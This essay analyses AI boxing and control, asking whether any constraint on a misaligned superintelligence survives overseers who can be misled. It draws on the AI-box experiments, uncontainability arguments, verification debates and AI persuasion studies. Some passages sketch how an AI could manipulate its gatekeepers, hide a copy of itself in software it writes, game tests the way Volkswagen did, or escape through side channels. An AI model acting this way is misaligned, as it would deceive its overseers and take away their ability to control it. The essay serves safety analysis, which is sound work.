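# Whether any constraint on a powerful AI can hold at every level of intelligence when its overseers can be misinformed

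## What the claim says and what would refute it

AI boxing means confining an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, chosen output channel. In the simplest case, the system runs on a computer with no network connection, and a person reads its text on one screen. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference entry on a web forum about AI risk, lists two challenges for any such scheme: stopping the system from interacting with the world and stopping it from talking the person into letting it out. Many proposals put an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions, in the box. The overseer is whoever decides whether to accept or act on the AI's output, and may be one person, a group, or a program weaker than the AI.

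Boxing limits what an AI can do, while a different line of work tries to shape what it wants. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses the established names for these approaches, capability control and motivational control. He lists restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires under capability control. Motivational control means designing a system that would not want to cause harm even without these safeguards. The two approaches overlap somewhat. Arbital's *AI boxing*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, includes under boxing the design of preferences that give an AI no incentive to leave the box or manipulate its operators.

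A constraint is any limit on what an AI can do or output that its designers intend to hold regardless of what the AI wants. The hard case is a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its overseers. Some writers hold that no constraint can contain a misaligned AI that is sufficiently intelligent. They argue that the strength of the constraint hardly matters, because the AI can lie to its overseers about matters they do not understand, and the overseers will then remove the constraint or carry out the AI's plan themselves.

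### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that for every constraint there is some level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI defeats it. The weaker form applies only to constraints that leave the AI useful. In both, the level may differ between constraints, so a better constraint may only raise the intelligence needed to defeat it. Neither form specifies how high the level is or implies that anyone will ever build a machine that reaches it.

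One constraint that holds at every level of intelligence would refute the strong form. To refute the weaker form, it would also have to leave the AI useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He was arguing against the idea that nobody could ever build a friendly AI, but the same logic applies to boxes.

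The strong form of the claim is false, because an AI that nobody has switched on misleads nobody, however capable the program would be if it ran. Luuk (2026) expresses this idea as a formula in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk scores an agent's intelligence I, its relevant knowledge K and its control C (the actions it is able to take) from 0 to 1, and breaks its impact on the world into IKC + KC + C. Every term contains C, so when C is zero the sum is zero whatever the value of I. The formula is only a schematic, which Luuk motivates with axioms and historical examples, but the relevant axiom, that an agent which can neither act nor communicate has negligible impact, is hard to dispute. However, communication counts as control, so C is above zero once somebody reads the AI's output, and the formula puts no limit on how far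 a clever system could raise C by talking.

A less trivial counterexample to the strong form of the claim is a superintelligence that can think as hard as it likes but can output only tic-tac-toe moves. A person who follows the known strategy for that game never loses, whoever the opponent is. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* accordingly treats every agent as containable at formal tic-tac-toe, as long as there is no real-world opponent to manipulate. That condition matters because an output channel includes everything outsiders can observe, such as silence and timing, and a human opponent might read something into the pauses. Having a simple program play the other side, with nobody watching, removes this problem. Yampolskiy concedes that a static tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code and calls such a program "fully controllable", but his example is a weak program rather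 than a superintelligence restricted to the game.

Both counterexamples involve useless systems, so the dispute is really about whether a useful one can be constrained. Yudkowsky makes this point in his list of lethal difficulties, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), using the example of a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't change what other people build. According to Arbital, the central difficulty of boxing is that the channel must carry information that matters to larger events without letting the AI manipulate its operators. Yampolskiy includes the benefit in his definition of the control problem, which asks how humanity can stay safely in control "while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

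The weaker form of the claim depends on how useful the AI has to be, and people set different standards. Yudkowsky counts an AI as useful only if it can do something large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example, which he describes as a mild overestimate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. Arbital applies a similar standard. It grants that a box reporting only whether given theorems have proofs might be safe, but sets the idea aside because nobody knows how to save the world with it. A mathematician would still find that box useful. Yampolskiy himself, interviewed on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), says that narrow systems could deliver the economic and scientific benefits people want, including cures for specific diseases. The weaker form is therefore a different claim under each standard, and a single constraint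 could refute it for someone who wants theorems but not for someone who wants the world's GPUs destroyed.

### Three ways to mislead an overseer

Misinformation here means output that leads overseers to a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true. The simplest kind is a false statement, such as a mechanic telling a driver that good brake pads have worn out. The driver could catch this by having someone else look at the pads.

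An estate agent can mislead a buyer just as well using only true statements. The agent describes the new kitchen, the quiet street and the good school, and leaves out that the cellar floods every winter. Checking each statement would not help the buyer, because they are all correct and the buyer doesn't know to ask about the cellar.

A plan can also mislead when the person approving it does not recognise its effects. Suppose a builder shows a homeowner accurate and complete drawings in which an interior wall is removed. The homeowner studies them and approves, not knowing that the wall holds up the floor above. Fact-checking and full disclosure would not have helped, because the drawings already showed everything. The homeowner needed to know how houses stand up. Pessimists worry most about this kind of misleading, because it can happen even when every statement is honest.

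### The argument from misinformation

With usefulness assumed, the case for the weaker form runs in five steps. Each later case puts pressure on one or two of them.

1. A useful AI must output something. A box that releases only checked proofs tests how narrow the output can become before the AI stops being useful.
2. Overseers act on the output. If they read it and never did anything differently, they might as well have left the machine off. A text-only box with a human gatekeeper tests this step, since the gatekeeper can resolve beforehand never to open the box.
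3. Some of the output concerns matters that the overseers do not understand. People consult a more capable system largely because it knows things they do not. The case of a working air conditioner shown to people of the tenth century, who could study the design and still not see why the air comes out cold, tests how far this gap can extend.
4. On those matters the overseers cannot tell true from false. Most of the cases bear on this premise. Software that judges or confines a program replaces the human overseer with a mechanical one; checked proofs and debate give a weak overseer a procedure to follow; a vault with deceivable cameras tests whether instruments can settle the matter; and experiments with outmatched judges measure how often they go wrong.
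5. So a misaligned AI can steer its overseers. The conclusion needs an AI that has something to gain by steering them, and question-answering systems with altered incentives test whether designers can remove the gain.

The first three premises are hard to deny of any AI worth consulting on difficult questions, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because understanding a subject and checking one claim about it are separate abilities, and a person can be much better at one than the other. For example, someone who could never work out the combination of a safe can still check one that a stranger offers by trying it.

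In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that overseers seldom need to check the output itself. An AI's output passes through a large and partly unknown world before it has its real consequences, so inspecting the output does not show whether those consequences will be good. For example, seeing that a safe opens does not show whether opening it was wise. He adds that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan before it runs, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. This is a good argument about plans, but it is weaker when applied to output whose whole value lies in being correct, such as the answer to a mathematical question that somebody had already decided to ask.

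Some evidence suggests that premise 4 is true of real overseers, at least when the overseer is a program. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model defended an answer under questioning from another, which then accepted or rejected it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, accepted answers were hardly more accurate than rejected ones. The paper attributes these near-chance verdicts to the questioner's lack of domain knowledge. The result covers only one kind of conversation on very hard questions and does not rule out a better procedure.

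An engineer could also try to avoid premise 4 by releasing only the AI outputs that overseers can check. The difficulty then returns to premise 1, because it is unclear whether the remaining outputs would still be useful.

### Who holds which view

Yampolskiy holds that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can hope at best to make it safer, which he thinks is not enough when the risk is human extinction. He argues from what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and regards capability control as a temporary measure at best. Six years later, on The Great Simplification, he applied this to confining an AI in a box. Watching a confined system lets information out, and the system can use that information to manipulate people or find technical flaws, so "you can never contain something that powerful if you inspect the outputs". Read literally, this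 does not rule out containment in a sealed box that nobody inspects, which would be useless, so it is a version of the weaker claim. He grants that boxing gives people more time, and he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

Yampolskiy's standard for success is also unusually strict. He compares lasting control to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine" that must never fail. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which restates the arguments of AI commentators as numbered premises, attributes to him the view that permanent safety is like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. By that standard, a constraint with even a tiny known chance of failure has already failed. He also observes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. That was a fair complaint against the field in 2020, but the lack of a proof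 doesn't show that control is impossible.

Yudkowsky holds that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems because people understand the human mind poorly, so human operators should expect a stronger system to defeat them with strategies they would not recognise. Yet he also insists, on MIRI's page, that nothing on his list concerns impossibility in principle. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The two statements are consistent because the textbook would teach people how to shape an AI's goals, and he does not suggest that it would contain a better box. He would also accept a powerful AI that did some great engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people, which is a far looser standard than Yampolskiy's.

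Verification researchers instead start with a powerful, untrusted prover that makes a claim and a weaker verifier that checks it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their hopes on two facts: no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the idea to a person questioning a language model. They allow the model unlimited computing power, so their guarantee cannot depend on how intelligent it is.

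Their running example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser writes down all J requirements the schedule must meet. In each round, the organiser draws one at random and checks the schedule against fixed records. If there is a conflict, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, whatever the AI says, so a false claim goes undetected for m rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/J)^m. With 100 requirements, it takes 299 draws to bring that below five percent, so checking all 100 once would be quicker. The example is therefore poor evidence that the method saves work, though it is good evidence that a guarantee can hold regardless of the AI's intelligence. To show that the method can save work, Zhang and colleagues use other tasks, such as a quick randomised test of a matrix multiplication.

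The theorem also allows for human error. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the chance that a false claim survives a round is at most 1 − c/J. But the theorem assumes that c holds whatever the AI has just written. An AI that could confuse the organiser about the check itself would lower c and weaken the guarantee. This is hard to imagine when the organiser only has to compare two clock times, but easier when the check is a step in an argument they only half follow.

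## A working air conditioner shown to the tenth century

An organiser who compares two clock times already knows everything the check requires. Writers on AI risk use an air conditioner to illustrate a case where people lack the necessary knowledge. If people in the tenth century were asked how the twentieth would cool a house, they would understand the problem and might have sensible ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, and they would not expect one to work even if they saw the complete blueprint.

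The blueprint shows a closed loop of pipe with a fluid inside. An electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes the fluid as a gas and heats it. The hot gas runs through a coil outside the house, where it loses heat to the outdoor air and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into pipe at much lower pressure, where it evaporates and becomes very cold, and a fan blows room air across that pipe. A careful tenth-century reader could follow every bend in the pipe, but nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, or that electricity could turn a motor, so the reader would see only a machine that pushes a fluid in a circle.

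*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list on MIRI's website, sets the story in the thirteenth century, but the date does not affect the argument. He uses the story to explain "magic", his term for a strategy that people would not understand even after seeing it.

### Strong uncontainability

An agent is called strongly uncontainable if it can use strategies that observers would not expect to work even if shown them, because the observers lack the background facts. Let S be a full description of the strategy and F the missing facts. The observers' estimate of P(success | S) is low, while P(success | S and F) is high. For the air conditioner, F includes the relation between pressure and temperature.

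For an overseer, the same gap matters most when a plan has side effects. The plan may work as described but also have another effect, to which the overseer assigns almost no probability because they lack some fact. The homeowner who approved removing a supporting wall was in this position.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of predicting a better chess player. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves, so weaker players cannot predict them all. But they know all the rules that Deep Blue relied on, and if somebody shows them a forced checkmate in three moves, they can confirm it by checking the possible replies. Some of its moves may need more calculation than a person can manage, but the final position still shows who won.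 The weaker player lacks computing power, whereas the tenth-century reader lacks knowledge of physics that a lifetime spent studying the blueprint would not provide.

An AI can also surprise people without being cleverer than they are. Arbital describes a program that is less competent than a human overall but searches options that humans find hard to search. In one well-known example, an evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the better ones, was meant to produce a clock circuit but produced a makeshift radio. It did this without any information about radio, because its search covered anything the hardware could physically do, including things its designers had not thought of. So overseers' ignorance of a domain can cause trouble even when the AI is not very intelligent.

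### Rich domains

How far this goes depends on the domain. A domain is rich, relative to a given intelligence, if its options are too numerous and irregular for that intelligence to find all the best ones, and if the intelligence doesn't know enough about the domain to rule outcomes out absolutely. Formal tic-tac-toe meets neither condition for an adult human. Formal chess meets only the first, since anyone who knows the rules can be certain that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. The human brain meets both conditions.

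Pessimists hold that almost every real-world problem is rich, because real things affect one another in many ways. Someone who wants to win a real game of chess can annoy, bribe or drug the opponent, swap pieces while the opponent looks away, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Arbital gives a more extreme example, in which a program confined to a game of tic-tac-toe could switch its transistors so that they act as a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player.

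"Almost every" is vague, so the claim also has a numerical version. In that version, people should assign at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable to any superintelligence with more complicated options than a machine that only reports whether statements have proofs in standard set theory. That risk is far too high for anyone deciding whether to switch the machine on. The claim is still much weaker than the slogan that no constraint survives, since it allows up to a two-in-three chance that a particular system is containable. The estimate reflects human ignorance, so learning more about a particular output channel could lower it.

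The historical argument for taking uncontainability seriously is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to have found all the laws that matter. This is a good reason to expect that some important facts are still unknown, but not that unknown facts bear on every question. For example, Euclid had proved that there is no largest prime number, so a tenth-century geometer who said that nobody would ever find one was right, and later discoveries have not changed that.

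Similarly, no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change the nucleus, which determines the element. Nuclear reactions can change one element into another, so this limit applies only to chemistry. There is weaker evidence for limits on physics as a whole. Faster-than-light travel would make it even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived, so their absence is slight evidence against unknown physics that allows such powers. An agent can therefore be called uncontainable only in a particular domain.

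However, an agent that cannot do something may still be able to make people believe it has. A swindler who cannot make gold can still gild a lead bar. A tenth-century buyer could catch this by weighing the bar and measuring how much water it displaces, because gold is about 1.7 times as dense as lead. But a swindler from the twentieth century could use tungsten, which has almost exactly the density of gold and which nobody isolated until 1783. The buyer would carry out the test correctly and get the wrong answer, because they would not know that another metal is as dense as gold. Sawing the bar in half would still expose the fraud. The buyer's safety depends on having at least one test that works without knowing that fact, and the buyer may not know which test that is.

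### No output both checkable and powerful

*AGI Ruin* applies these ideas to overseers in several of its points. In point 28, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI considers options that people do not, so they cannot check all the possibilities themselves. In point 29, he argues that people cannot determine an output's consequences by inspecting it. In point 36, he applies the air conditioner example to the human mind to support his view that boxing works only on weak systems.

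Point 30, which matters most here, concerns pivotal acts, Yudkowsky's name for actions on the scale of destroying the world's GPUs. If people cannot already carry out such an act, the AI's plan must draw on something they do not know, at the least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky infers that people could not use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. He concludes on MIRI's page that no output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world safely after they have checked it.

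The premise about what the AI knows "at the least" is too weak to support this conclusion. The stranger who offered the combination of a safe also knew something of this kind, and trying the combination was enough to check it. Point 30 is plausible because it requires overseers to foresee all the effects of a plan. Yudkowsky adds that nobody could give such a guarantee even about an unaligned human who was as intelligent as they are and trying to fool them. That is surely right, but it shows how demanding the standard is. Nobody foresees all the effects of a new bridge or drug. Engineers and doctors try to put limits on the effects that matter, and the real disagreement is whether overseers could do that for a plan they only partly understand.

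Safety researchers disagree about point 30. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives the views of eight members of the AI company DeepMind's alignment team on each point of the list. Points 28 and 36 were among the most agreed upon, and point 30 was among the most controversial. One member rejected point 30, arguing that checking is easier than producing, and another rejected it because of the idea of a pivotal act. On point 29, one member agreed strongly, while another thought that people might be able to judge a plan's consequences by examining the AI's reasoning. Eight people from one company are a small sample, but their answers show that someone can accept that human operators are poor guards and still think that those operators could check an AI's work.

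In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes the need for any single great act. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI would do. If he is right, an output can be useful without saving the world, and overseers could check a long series of smaller contributions. They would still have to watch for contributions that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

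Christiano also doubts that the gap between people and AI will resemble the gap between the tenth century and the twentieth. AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting humans, and they may gain most of their scientific knowledge through reasoning and experiments that human scientists would recognise. In that case, the AI would supply the missing facts along with an account of how it found them. He calls the question very unclear and thinks Yudkowsky is too confident about it. The tenth-century comparison assumes the worst case, in which the blueprint comes without a physics textbook.

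### Cold air on the hand

In Arbital's version, the people of the eleventh century are shown a sketch of the air conditioner "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". The example would look very different if they saw it running or were told how it worked.

Suppose the visitor brings a working unit and something to power it. The householder holds a hand in front of the vent and feels cold air. This test requires no knowledge of physics and works equally well whoever designed the machine. People may therefore be unable to recognise in advance that a design will work, yet still be able to find out once they have the machine. Premise 4 of the argument from misinformation, that overseers cannot tell true from false on matters they do not understand, is thus false for the claim "this machine blows cold air".

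An explanation would also help, even from a visitor nobody trusts. The householder can check the claim that squeezing a gas heats it by blocking the outlet of a hand pump, working it hard, and feeling it get warm. The householder can test many background facts separately like this, then return to the blueprint knowing more. This takes time, and the visitor chooses which facts to mention.

Running an air conditioner reveals only the effects that people think to check for and can wait to see. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, which neither burn nor poison people, and every test in a kitchen confirmed this. In 1974 two chemists worked out that the same fluids destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The harm was delayed and happened far from the machines, so a householder could not have discovered it by running one at home, even for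 forty years.

The designer may also build the machine to pass its tests. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Volkswagen deceived testers who knew well how engines work. A misaligned AI that designs a machine could do the same. Point 31 of *AGI Ruin* makes this argument about the AI's own behaviour, which the AI can adjust to what its observers want to see.

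Some effects leave no chance to use what a test reveals. Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to what he calls the first critical try, the first time people run a system able to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He writes on MIRI's page that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. If an air conditioner fails, the room stays warm and its owner can try another. Testing is therefore an adequate reply to the air conditioner example, but not to the case Yudkowsky meant it to illustrate.

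### Whether checking is easier than producing

Overseers who cannot safely run a plan have to judge it some other way. The main reason for optimism is that judging work usually takes less skill than doing it. Christiano makes this argument in reply to point 30, which he calls "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check, and a user can quickly tell whether a website works even if a team of engineers took years to write it.

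John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this is badly wrong, and he argues from ordinary shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it needs to be, in ways he had not noticed when he bought it. Buyers do not know what to look for, so manufacturers gain nothing by fixing such faults. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI to have the same trouble.

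Wentworth's favourite example is an air conditioner. A portable unit with one hose cools its hot parts with air from the room, then blows that air out of the window. Warm air leaks into the house to replace it and undoes part of the cooling. A unit with two hoses cools its hot parts with outdoor air instead. He announced a test in *Preregistration* (2022). *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports what happened when he added a second hose, made of cardboard, to his own unit and hung thermometers around the room.

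He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50 percent, and Christiano had predicted 33 to 43 percent. The increase was 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent with it on high. Both predictions were too high, partly because of the measure used. With the unit switched off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool, so most of the measured difference did not come from the air conditioner.

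| Fan on high | One hose | Two hoses |
|---|---|---|
| Room cooler than outdoors by | 18.7°F | 22.2°F |
| Room cooler than with the unit off by | 2.6°F | 5.1°F |

Measured against the room with the unit off, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling. Wentworth warns that this result is suspect because he chose the comparison after seeing the data. It is also suspect because the outdoor temperature had dropped to 82°F during the test with the unit off, while it was between 85 and 88°F during most of the other tests. Subtracting 13.1 from the two figures in the top row roughly corrects for this and gives 5.6 and 9.1, a ratio of about 1.6. Other estimates in the same dispute ranged from no real difference to an efficiency loss of 20 to 30 percent.

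Anyone in the room could tell that the machine cooled it, but people who understood the physics and had the machine running in front of them could not agree on how well. One commenter objected that the one-hose unit had done its job, since it had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is colder than most people want. This is a fair defence of the buyer's judgement about comfort, but it works less well for wasted electricity, which the buyer sees later as part of a bill for the whole house.

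The air conditioner example involves no deception. When the producer is an adversary, the claim that checking is easier than producing needs more care. A standard counterexample comes from the theory of computation. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Optimists reply that a customer does not have to judge every program, but can ask for one that obviously stops and reject anything else. A dishonest supplier would then try to write a program that seems certain to stop but does not.

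In that case a third party might find the trick and explain it, and following such an explanation is usually much easier than finding the trick. In one contest, programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful, and laypeople can quickly understand at least some of the winning entries once somebody points to the right line. But an overseer about to carry out an irreversible plan needs to know that no faults remain, and confirming one fault doesn't establish that. Even honest work can defeat this kind of check. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. This problem largely disappears where a machine can check every step of a proof, but most plans do not come with such a proof.

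Wentworth adds that people often cannot write down what they want to check. He has no test for whether a fridge is the best one by his own long-term values, and a proof would not help, because he could not tell whether the proof described those values correctly. He also imagines a product that works only if each of a hundred workers does their part properly. When it fails, the worker who made one connector still cannot tell whether that connector was at fault.

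Overseers could respond by rejecting any output they cannot check to their satisfaction. That would protect them from many bad plans, and Christiano's view implies that plenty of valuable work would still get through. How much they would lose depends on how much of the AI's best work resembles the air conditioner, which a tenth-century household with only the blueprint would have had to reject under this rule.

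## A text-only box with a human gatekeeper

A person guarding a boxed AI can refuse to let it out without understanding it, just as a tenth-century household could refuse an air conditioner. Yudkowsky kept meeting people who argued that if the AI can only send text and the guard has firmly decided to say no, nothing it writes can get it out. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI in a private online chat and paying the other player if they kept him in the box.

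### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell for $10, and the second that July against David McFadzean for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players had agreed only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. After the second game he wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to try it:

- The AI player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper any real reward.
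- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.
- The AI player decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs within the story. A gatekeeper cannot announce that the AI's cancer cure killed the patients.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI.
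- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

A gatekeeper could therefore type "no" every few minutes until the time ran out and collect the money.

People later offered Yudkowsky much larger sums, such as $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing him. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reports playing three more games on these terms. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

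Justin Corwin later ran 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he and Yudkowsky won many games but not all. Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013. That September, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, but Tuxedage lost two more games later that month. A more recent account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, comes from a player who had been confident of keeping the box shut.

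### What the games can show

If the players reported their results honestly, some people who expect never to open the box will open it after a few hours of conversation with another person. A much more capable AI could presumably do whatever the human players did. Their wins are therefore evidence that a firm decision to keep the box closed isn't enough, and an AI might have won even the games they lost.

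The games are much weaker evidence of how often a gatekeeper would fail. Even if Yudkowsky had drawn his five opponents at random, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent. But the opponents volunteered. For the early games he wanted people who advocated boxing and could not imagine an AI persuading them, and the later opponents were mostly curious and could afford to lose the money. Nobody selected or trained any of them for resistance to persuasion.

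The gatekeepers also knew that they were talking to a man at a keyboard and that opening the box would hurt no one. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game to Yudkowsky later said they had played to see his methods and had intended not to care about the money. A gatekeeper who believed that a mistake might kill people would have a stronger reason to keep refusing.

Yudkowsky says he used no bribe and no special trick, and "just did it the hard way". He keeps the transcripts secret so that sceptics cannot read the winning argument and insist it would not have worked on them. That is a fair worry, but without the transcripts readers cannot tell whether his method would work outside the game or what a real project should guard against. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

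Some of the rules put the gatekeeper in a weaker position than a real gatekeeper would need to be in. A real project could require five people to agree, let them talk to each other, and run tests whose results the AI does not invent. Yudkowsky suggests variants with committees but says he has no time to run them.

### Opening the box and following its advice

Because only voluntary release counts, the AI player does not win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, a machine that builds things on the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky writes that a real AI could obviously use this to get loose. Under his rules, though, a gatekeeper who takes the blueprint and then refuses to release the AI for the rest of the two hours collects the money.

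The game tests whether an AI can persuade a guard to open the box. It leaves out the danger that people will follow harmful advice while the box stays shut.

A rule never to release the AI is a sensible safeguard against an AI that could persuade its gatekeeper. A project can strengthen the rule by building the machine without network hardware, so that no single guard is able to release the AI. The AI would then have to persuade people to rebuild the machine, which would give their colleagues time to object.

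But suppose a water company asks a boxed AI how to cut its costs. The AI recommends a cheap new lining for the pipes, the engineers find nothing wrong with it, and they install it across the city. Ten years later the lining breaks down and poisons people. Nobody released the AI, so a gatekeeper who could never be persuaded to release it would not have prevented the harm.

Advice can also cause a release that nobody notices. If the AI writes software to control the company's pumps and hides a copy of itself inside, the engineers release the copy when they install the software. The rule forbids this, but the engineers would have to know what they were installing to obey it.

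A gatekeeper can decide in advance never to open the box, but the AI is useful only if people act on some of its advice. The engineers must judge which advice to follow, and they may not know the fact that would reveal a flaw in it.

Yudkowsky suggests another variant in which the AI player can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse gift", and a third person reads the chat to decide whether this happened. It would be hard to learn much from such a game, because a human player cannot invent a pipe lining with a hidden flaw that real engineers would miss. Under the ordinary rules, the AI player announces a cure for cancer and the cure counts as real, so the gatekeeper never has any real advice to examine.

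### A box that leaks nothing

If the AI's messages are the problem, designers might try to build a box that lets no information out. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this idea in 2010 and called it a leakproof singularity. A singularity is a runaway growth in machine intelligence. The AI would live in a simulated world whose laws prevented anything inside from affecting the world outside. People would watch how it behaved and then decide whether to give it more access.

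Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof box is "impossible, or at least pointless", because people must observe an AI to get any use from it, and observing it lets information out. The observers can also give the AI access to the outside world, and its behavior may be able to lead them to do so even if it never addresses them directly.

He also worried about information reaching the AI. An AI that has read human writing can learn a great deal about human psychology, and even the design of a simulated world may contain hints about its designers. So he advised people not to communicate with such systems and to give them as little information about humans as possible. Developers of language models have done the opposite, training them on enormous quantities of human writing and deploying them to converse with people.

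Chalmers was right that a useful box must leak something, but he needs a further argument for his claim that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will. Even a single yes or no is a leak, and how much harm it can do depends on what people have arranged to do with each answer. He still thought simulated worlds were worth using for early systems, which would be safer there than in robot bodies.

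Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, start from an oracle, which is designed to be useful. They regard the people as the most vulnerable part of an oracle project, and not only because a superintelligence may manipulate those who talk to it. Builders may also relax the precautions out of pride in their work or overconfidence, and whoever controls the oracle may use it to seize power, even if every answer is honest.

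The possible remedies include cutting the oracle off physically, wiping its memory at intervals, and shaping its motives. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, also lists a virtual world in which an AI might reveal hostile intentions before it reached the real one. These measures do not all address the same danger:

- Physical isolation makes escape harder but does not improve the answers.
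- Wiping the oracle's memory makes it harder to win over an operator gradually or spread a plan across many conversations. One bad answer can still do harm.
- A virtual world helps only if the AI does not realise that people are watching, or does not care.
- Better motives would help against both escape and bad advice. Designers who could reliably produce them would have much less need for a box, although some proposals ask only for an oracle that gains nothing by misleading people.

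Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". An oracle cannot carry out its own plans, so people have a chance to stop a bad one. But they have to recognise that it is bad, and they may be tired, ambitious or in a hurry.

### How well current AI systems persuade people

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on far more people than ever played the AI-box game. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested it on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

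In the average condition, a conversation of about nine minutes with the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. When they went back to some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. These figures show no sudden jump at which people become helpless, but the largest model in the study was far from superintelligent, and the trend may not continue.

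Facts and evidence worked best. Models told to concentrate on them moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Across the study, 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
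| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition and between six and seven in the most persuasive ones. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. This is only mildly reassuring, because many true statements can also mislead if the speaker leaves out an important fact.

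A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, and the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat every group. The table shows the shift in opinion on the same kind of 100-point scale.

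| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
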